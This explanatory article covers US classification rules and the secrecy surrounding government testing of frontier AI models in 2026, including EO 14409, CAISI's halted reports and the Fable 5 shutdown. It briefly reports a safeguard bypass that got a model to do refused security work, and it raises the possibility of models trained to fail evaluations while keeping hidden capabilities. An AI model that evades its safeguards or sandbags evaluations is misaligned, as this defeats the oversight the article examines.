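# Classification, security clearances and secrecy in AI risk policy

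## What classification and clearances are, and how AI risk work uses them

Classification is a government's practice of formally marking information whose disclosure would harm national security and limiting it to authorised people. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Both practices developed around weapons, codes and spying. In the 2020s they spread to some work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as government agencies began running capability evaluations. These test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could help someone break into computers or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

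The results of an evaluation may help an attacker, but legislators, outside scientists and voters need them to judge whether a model is safe to release and whether the testers did their work well. Secrecy can keep a working attack from people who would use it, but it can also hide a faulty test from the people most likely to notice the fault. Much of the dispute over secrecy in AI policy is about this harm to accuracy, outside review and democratic control, and the dispute depends on rules that few people outside government encounter.

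### Levels, authority and access

US officials classify information under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still governed classification in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) named it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO is the body in the National Archives that supervises the classification system.

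The three classification levels differ by the harm expected from unauthorised disclosure. An official marks information Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. At each level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who seriously doubts the need to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one torn between two levels must choose the lower, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce either rule in court. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

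The order lets only a few people make the first decision to classify information, and it calls them original classification authorities. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials who have been delegated the power in writing. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight subject categories. Three of these cover most of what AI evaluators look for: weapons of mass destruction, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.

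Everyone else who marks a document copies an earlier decision. An agency writes a classification guide, which lists the classified facts about a subject and the level of each, and any employee or contractor who later writes those facts down applies the listed level. One ruling on the scores of a hacking test can therefore determine the classification of every report that mentions a score, even if the ruling was wrong. In August 2026 the US Air Force told potential suppliers that hundreds of military officials with original classification authority relied on outdated programs, with high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Air Force was looking for a replacement and had reason to describe the old system harshly, but Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, made much the same complaint in a memo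 that October.

A classification marking usually lasts ten years, and an official may extend it to 25. A few subjects, such as the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, have longer terms. These periods are long for AI, where a leading model seldom stays ahead for a year.

To see classified information, a person must normally have a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The order defines a need to know as a finding within the executive branch that the person requires that particular information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function." A biologist with a Top Secret clearance for one project is not entitled to see the results of a hacking test. Wanting to check the government's work does not count as a need to know unless an agency has asked for the check. Agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement for historians and some former senior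 officials, but the order has no such waiver for scientific reviewers. An agency head may give uncleared people the classified information they need to respond to an imminent threat to life.

Physical rules narrow access further. Staff may not take classified material off official premises without permission, and they read the most sensitive material in guarded rooms where phones are not allowed. Classified computer networks are generally not connected to the internet. Hackers who broke into systems at the Central Intelligence Agency and at least two other spy agencies in November 2026 reached only unclassified information, according to officials and press accounts cited in WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). The security rules for classified networks come from a committee under the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking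 and signals agency, as Hernandez (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency.

Because of this separation, an AI model must be on the secure network before testers can ask it classified questions. Typing a classified question into a company's ordinary servers would disclose it to whoever runs them. ExecutiveGov reports that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the military's classified networks.

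### Four kinds of closure

People often call an evaluation "secret" without asking who closed it. There are four possibilities, and the remedies differ.

| Kind of closure | Who decides | Who can challenge the decision | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An original classification authority | Authorised holders, within the agency and then before an appeals panel; any US person can request declassification | Job or clearance; prison in serious cases |
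| Withheld unclassified government information | The agency that holds it | Anyone, through a public records request and then a lawsuit | Discipline for employees; loss of contracts for companies |
| Company confidentiality | The company and whoever signs its agreement | A party to the agreement, by negotiation or in court | Damages, a court order, loss of access to the model |
| A researcher's decision not to publish | The researcher or the laboratory | Nobody formally, though colleagues can argue | No legal penalty; perhaps some lost trust |

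Insiders are in a stronger position than outsiders to challenge classification. Executive Order 13526 encourages them to challenge markings they think improper, and agencies must protect them from retribution and offer an impartial review. Outsiders can only request declassification. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that any US person can do this. The agency has a year to give its first answer and 180 days to decide an internal appeal (ISOO 2026). After a final refusal or a missed deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overrules them. But the panel can return an unanswered request to the agency, which then gets another year. ISOO reports that more than 1,200 appeals were pending in August 2026, over half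 of them because an agency had missed a deadline. This process is far too slow for a scientist who wants to check the test of a model already on sale.

Someone who leaks classified information can be reprimanded, suspended without pay or dismissed, and can face up to ten years in prison under the main disclosure offences of the Espionage Act of 1917. In principle, officials who knowingly or negligently classify information that should not be classified can face the same administrative sanctions.

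Agencies withhold some unclassified information from the public, including personal data, companies' trade secrets and internal drafts. Much of this material is labelled controlled unclassified information (CUI). President Obama set up the current CUI programme by executive order to replace a patchwork of agency policies that were often hidden from the public themselves (Federal Register, 2010). All federal agencies must now run a CUI programme (ISOO, 2026). Reading CUI does not require a clearance, and the label alone does not entitle an agency to refuse a records request. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for power to withhold such records, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026).

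Contractors also have reasons to keep quiet about unclassified work. An order that President Trump issued in November 2026 requires them to tell the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold whatever the White House considers privileged. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that a company that refuses may lose its contract or its eligibility for new ones, while a company that complies may face contempt proceedings in Congress.

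A company can require confidentiality without finding that disclosure would be dangerous. An outside evaluator who wants to test a model before its release usually signs an agreement, which may cover the model's design, the results, the right to publish, or even the fact that a test took place. The same clause can protect a method for making a weapon or the date of a product launch. An evaluator who depends on early access may fear losing it more than being sued. Government testers accept such terms too. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), issued in June, sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability and allows developers to lend models to the government under nondisclosure and intellectual-property requirements.

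The last kind of closure is older than most of the official rules for keeping science secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that in 1940 physicists who feared a German atomic bomb began to withhold their own papers, reportedly at Leo Szilard's urging. Probably the most important of these papers indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Publishing the American result might have corrected their error. Nobody can know whether it would have, and much of the underlying science was already in print, but withholding a few numbers may have mattered a great deal.

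### Information hazards

The physicists feared what is now called an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The harm can be trivial, such as spoiling a detective novel for a friend by telling her who the murderer is.

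Bostrom also distinguished several ways that information does harm, and two of them recur in arguments about AI testing. Detailed data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A bare idea can also be dangerous, because people who know that something is possible know where to look. An evaluator who deletes the working attack from a report but keeps the sentence "the model can do this" has removed the data and left the idea. The definition of an information hazard does not settle whether the idea alone helps anyone, which is a factual question. Calling a finding an information hazard means that it carries a risk, and someone must still weigh that risk against the benefits of publication.

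### One evaluation from design to report

Suppose a company called Alder is about to release a model, and a government team wants to know how well the model can hack. The company and all the numbers are invented.

The team first chooses a threat to focus on, in this case attacks against water utilities. Even that choice may be classified, because it hints at weaknesses the government knows about. The team then writes 40 tasks. Twenty-five are puzzles like those students solve in hacking contests. The other 15 are replicas of real control systems with flaws that nobody has yet repaired, and attackers could practice on them if they were published. The puzzles are harmless, but the team may also choose to withhold them, because a model trained on the answers would score well without being able to hack.

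Alder now supplies a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. It wants that version kept confidential, along with anything the testers learn about how the model works. Under EO 14409, the government may have access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, the organisations chosen to use it ahead of general release.

The model's score depends on how it is prompted. Given a plain instruction, it solves 9 of 40 tasks. Given hacking software, a way to keep notes and ten attempts at each task, it solves 22. A description of the second method would come close to instructions for an attacker, so there is a case for classifying it. But without that description, readers can't tell how much help the model had in solving 22 tasks, and if they see only the first score, they will think the model much weaker than it is.

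The testers' names may also be withheld. An intelligence agency may classify the identities of any testers who work for it, and a contractor's agreement may keep its staff anonymous. A critic would want the names to check, for example, whether the testers knew how to attack a water plant and whether any of them also did paid work for Alder.

A total score of 22 could mean 22 puzzles and no replicas, or 12 puzzles and 10 replicas. The second result is far more alarming, and readers can tell the two apart only if they see the breakdown. But an attacker who saw it would also learn which control systems the model can enter.

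A benchmark score has to be compared with a threshold, say 20 tasks, to mean anything. EO 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a score of 22 was close to the threshold, or whether someone changed the threshold after seeing the score.

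The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting other officials. The Federal Register text provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to be published, so Alder's customers might never learn that there was a finding. The scheme is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement, so Alder may release its model whatever the finding.

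The last step is to write the report. Executive Order 13526 directs the report's writers to mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, to move a small classified part into an annex so that the rest can circulate. But the order also lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something harmful. For example, twenty-five harmless puzzle results might together show where the model is strongest, so officials could classify the set and leave less of the report open. A cleared official with a need to know can read the whole report, while Alder sees what the agencies choose to share. A university researcher may get one paragraph confirming that a test took place, if Alder agrees, because declassifying a score does not release anyone from a nondisclosure agreement.

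## How US government testing of frontier models became secret

American officials were planning classified tests of AI models well before EO 14409. President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI directed the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. It also directed the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to test whether models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The same memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, the AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing. A month later the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought in evaluators from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments.

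President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to convene the taskforce. On 5 June 2026, Trump issued his own directive on AI and national security, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, and directs several of them to help companies protect data centres and AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum's passage on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street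 Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. By the time the memorandum was issued, the White House was already taking control of what CAISI published.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before their release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the total rose to five companies, as The Decoder noted in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the public had not yet seen.

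Developers frequently gave the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures how often it refuses. Testers also need a version that complies, to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Such a version would be valuable to a thief, so the company and the government both have reason to guard it. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies could take part and send their comments through the taskforce.

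According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and evaluation. But CAISI was a civilian agency that could share its findings with the public and other researchers, and it regularly published reports on what models could do and how they compared.

Later in May the announcement of the new agreements disappeared from the government's website. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, ARY News carried a Reuters report that the link first led to an error page and then to CAISI's site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Journal's sources later said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. Copies of the text stayed in circulation.

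### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that executive order on 2 June. Section 3, which sets up the testing, is only a few hundred words long in the Federal Register, and small differences in its wording have mattered a good deal since.

The order gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of the standards institute that houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI by name.

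Clause (a) creates the classified benchmark. It covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak cyber capabilities would not become a covered frontier model. The order contains no public definition of that term. The NSA director's role is also slightly unclear. The clause refers to determining the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but it leaves open who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The usual reading, which the Atlantic Council adopts in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), is that the NSA's benchmarking determines which models are covered. The national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA must be consulted, but the clause gives none of them a veto.

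Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers may ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered one. They may then lend a covered model to the government, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days. The 30 days count back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as 30 days before release. The text sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else gets it, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

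The last part of clause (b) lets developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The partners' early access is supposed to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier section of the order mentions operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of covered models, but the order doesn't set criteria for choosing partners or require the list to be published.

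Clause (c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It therefore limits only what officials can do under section 3 and doesn't affect any power they already hold under another law. The order's closing provisions add that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that believed its cooperation had stopped being voluntary could not sue under clause (c) alone.

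Section 2 of the order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with the NSA, CISA, the national cyber director and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wished to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't interfere with one another, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. Software flaws need secrecy mainly until people have installed the patches, so the case for secrecy weakens over time, which may not be true for tests of a model's abilities. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering vulnerability data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget year.

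### CAISI stops publishing

In the week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. CAISI ended its public work but continued testing models and working with other agencies.

The Journal relied on unnamed people, who disagreed about the motive. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation. Some were angry with him because they thought the order had created a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Her statement gave no security reason for withholding the reports.

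That omission matters because, in the terms of the earlier table, this was a decision to withhold unclassified government information. As reported, the assessments stopped appearing without anyone having ruled that their release would damage national security. An official who classifies information must describe the expected harm, but nobody had to do so here.

OpenAI had told officials that CAISI was important and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow new products whichever agency ran it. A company might prefer a civilian tester because it expects fewer delays, so OpenAI's support for CAISI is weak evidence about which arrangement is safer.

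The halt outlasted its stated purpose. The White House declared the framework complete at the start of August, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing an order that explicitly created no licensing requirement, the administration used a different law to restrict two Anthropic models. The company had recently released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a restricted group of customers. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to do security work it was supposed to refuse, and Amazon warned the government.

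Officials say they tried persuasion first. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official as saying the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort".

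Anthropic's side describes a much more abrupt demand. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also lacked specifics. The company had to infer that the government was worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards.

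Bloomberg News saw the letter, which Lutnick had signed. Its report, published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), describes a ban on giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a Commerce Department licence, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The letter cited export-control law but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off everyone, including Americans. Fable's users lost access by about ten that night.

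The two accounts of the day are fairly consistent, since officials could have pleaded with the company in the morning and set a deadline in the afternoon. The remaining dispute is whether they ever told Anthropic enough for it to judge the request. The government has published no specific description of the threat that would help an outsider decide.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said that other models already on the market could do what Amazon had shown, and that defenders did such work routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The company also said that its safeguards had stopped the researchers from producing working attack code, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Sacks presented the order as temporary, writing that the administration hoped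 Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release.

Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, a government laboratory, had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", Cybersecurity Dive reported. If that is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because weakness in the original safeguards had prompted the order. But CAISI was under instructions not to publish, so the public learned of its finding from Anthropic, the company it favoured. Outsiders could not see which attacks the researchers had tried or whether these included Amazon's.

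Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to certain trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026). In the same letter he reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

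Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks forbidden behaviour. The company said the classifier would stop the techniques in Amazon's report 99.9 per cent of the time, CyberScoop reported, but would also flag more harmless requests for routine coding and debugging. The fix therefore also inconvenienced ordinary programmers and people who used the model to defend their own systems.

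Anthropic also accepted conditions that it look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. DW reported similar terms, based on a copy of Lutnick's letter that Reuters had seen. Fortune (2026) later reported that the company had also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had promised to do much of what section 3 only invites developers to do.

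The process left few public records. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register. The Atlantic Council contrasts that practice with the private negotiation over Fable 5, which gave the next company no guidance on what would trigger a similar order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The agencies that Trump had put in charge of judging models' cyber capabilities ten days earlier apparently had no formal role in the first decision to restrict a model.

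### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government asked OpenAI to limit a release rather than ordering it to. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, that the government had asked for the limited launch, and that it had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

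These statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical article from a left-leaning policy institute. They show that the government asked and that OpenAI would have preferred to launch openly. They do not give the government's reasons, and OpenAI did not say what officials had found in the models or what would have happened if it had refused. The order sets out the administration's general position that developers take part by choice.

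The institute argues that OpenAI had come to have a choice in name only. The company had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request as a demand. The timing makes this plausible, but it doesn't prove that anyone threatened OpenAI, which might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with a government that was also its customer. The institute also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

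The reported approval came twelve days after the limited preview, well within the 30 days that the order allows. But section 3 provides for the government to examine a model before the developer shares it with partners, and does not provide for official approval before general release. If Axios described the July decision correctly, the government was exercising a power over general release that, under clause (c), the section does not create.

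The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence about the framework than it first seems, because the framework did not yet exist in June and the Commerce Department acted under export law. The case does show that clause (c) leaves the government free to use its other powers if a developer declines to take part.

### The unreleased framework

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been completed by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the official would not say what the final version contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many policymakers had expected to read. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

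The next day officials went through the document with invited companies at the White House. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration had no plan to release it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Sources defended the secrecy to The Daily Signal by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving (*SCOOP*, 2026). Agencies often publish drafts and revise them, so a document's still evolving is a poor reason for permanent secrecy. National security could justify withholding particular passages, but the White House did not say which.

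Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. "Closed-source" means the developer keeps the model on its own systems and sells access to it. The framework excluded open models, which anyone can download and run, and reportedly stated that nothing in it should restrict them once released.

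Excluding open models makes some practical sense, because a government cannot easily recall a model that thousands of people have copied. But a company could release an open model with the same hacking ability as a closed one and never enter the review. The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the review to open models. Without access to the text, nobody outside the process could tell whether the reported definition was still in force.

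The reported rules included ordinary precautions: officials would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. The rules also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they meant to sell. This should make the results more relevant to the public, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find. Officials from several agencies would share the review, and firms with less advanced models would probably not be included.

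People in the industry told Semafor that secrecy about the rules might deter companies from taking part, because those that had not been briefed did not know what they would be agreeing to. Semafor also reported that officials were planning a public event to promote the framework, though they would not publish it. Axios could not establish whether any foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain, whose own institute tests many of the same models, did not respond.

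The White House kept the framework unpublished through the autumn. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, found it still unreleased on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models were covered, who had access to the framework and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. By the end of the year, a lawsuit had been filed to obtain the text.

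### The position in late 2026

In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Marine Corps guidance on the order, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies and leaves security rules unchanged.

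CAISSI was small for the work expected of it. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement left after a few months. The head of the parent institute then served as acting director alongside his main job, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

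On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report in The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, their role dated from about April, before the May agreements and before the order to stop publishing.

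The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two former officials who said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may differ only because of how far the transfer had gone, and both rest on anonymous sources. Informal reporting is hard for outsiders to examine because there may be no document showing who gave an instruction or changed a finding.

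Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could run better tests and still be unable to share the results.

Trump placed the centre under a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The group had 120 days, until February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also told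 AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon official showed a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. The other two leaders come from civilian agencies, so the group's membership alone does not establish whether he is right.

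The administration was meanwhile asking companies to check themselves. On 29 September, six companies had signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each board. Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls were to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company would aim to have its board committee review compliance by then. The White House statement gave no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

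## The argument for keeping dangerous findings among cleared people

A serious test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon has to contain some of the knowledge needed to build it. Somebody must write the questions, judge the model's answers and store both. Defenders of closed testing argue that this work belongs with cleared people on secure networks, and that public reports should leave most of it out. Their case is stronger for some kinds of information than for others, because some leaks would do harm for a few weeks and others for decades.

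### What each kind of leak would do

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can get a novice past the step at which most attempts at a biological weapon fail. Their test question identifies the step, and the marking scheme gives the solution. The marking scheme is probably more dangerous to publish, because a novice can already ask a chatbot the question and get ten plausible answers, but without the marking scheme can't tell which would work. It would also stay dangerous for a very long time, since the biology doesn't change when a better model comes out.

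Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability are dangerous partly because they work on other models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators who may retrain a model and inspect its safety classifiers learn how to get past its safeguards, and that this knowledge would help an adversary if it leaked. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can respond to a leaked bypass, as Anthropic did with its new classifier after Amazon's report on Fable 5. It can do much less about a leaked combination of prompts and software tools that makes any capable model better at hacking, because an attacker could use that with an open model on their own hardware, and perhaps with later open models too.

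When testers have a model probe real software, it may find flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Publishing such a flaw before a patch exists gives every attacker a chance to exploit it. As with the flaws reported to GOLD EAGLE, the need for secrecy fades as people install the patches, though the owners of industrial equipment can take years to do so.

The argument for a secret threshold is that developers could otherwise train models to score just below it. That would make the public safer if the model became worse at hacking, but it would be dangerous if the model learned to fail the government's tasks while keeping the ability they are meant to measure. To train a model that way, a developer needs to know the tasks more than the threshold. Hiding the threshold still helps a little, since a developer who doesn't know it can't tell how many tasks the model should fail. But Axios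 reported that officials may share the threshold with AI developers "as appropriate", and developers are best placed to exploit it.

Some tests also draw on what American spies know about foreign programmes. If spies learn that a hostile government is preparing to attack a particular kind of power-station controller, testers will want to know whether a model would help with the attack. Publishing that test could reveal to the government that it was being watched. It might then change its methods or start looking for an informant, and the United States could lose a source that took years to develop. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capabilities in AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Outsiders can do little to check a claim that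 disclosure would expose a source, because the evidence is secret too.

### Why developers might lend more to people who keep secrets

Developers decide how much access to give evaluators, and they have reasons to limit it. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator with deep access could infer details of a model's size and design from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or take what they learned at one company to a competitor. A malicious evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to mount a cyberattack. Some findings would also embarrass the company.

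Tests get worse when developers limit evaluators' access. Outside evaluators can often only send prompts to a model and read its replies. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo, both outside evaluators, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test of a restricted model can miss a dangerous ability that a longer test of an unrestricted one would find. If a promise of secrecy persuades a developer to give more access, secrecy makes the results more accurate. This is the best answer to the complaint that closed testing always makes results less accurate.

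Developers have some reason to fear spies. The FBI has charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room where, according to the criminal complaint, people discussed topics including proprietary research and the company's dealings with government. Asianet Newsable reported that Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States in AI, though he did not claim that a foreign state was behind it. If the charge is true, the spy worked for the developer, so requiring clearances for every government tester would not have stopped him.

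Trust may not require classification, however. Charnock and colleagues list other safeguards, including controlled interfaces, access logs, accounts that expire, guarded document rooms, staff screening and nondisclosure agreements. They conclude that such measures could probably let companies manage the risks of giving outside evaluators more access. Developers also frequently lent models with reduced safeguards to CAISI while it was still publishing reports, so they evidently tolerated a tester that kept some things secret and published others.

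The later record of cooperation is harder to interpret. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In September, CBS News reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its powerful new model, Astra, for review and called the process "productive". Both companies acted after the Fable 5 shutdown, and outsiders cannot tell how much they cooperated out of trust and how much out of fear of a similar order.

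Classification is hardest to replace when the evaluators need weapons knowledge. A nondisclosure agreement can stop a physicist from repeating a company's secrets, but it doesn't permit her to reveal the government's. If she has worked on warheads, she can't tell uncleared engineers which of a model's answers are right. But she can test the model in a secure room, and her agency can then decide what to pass on.

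### The nuclear classifier

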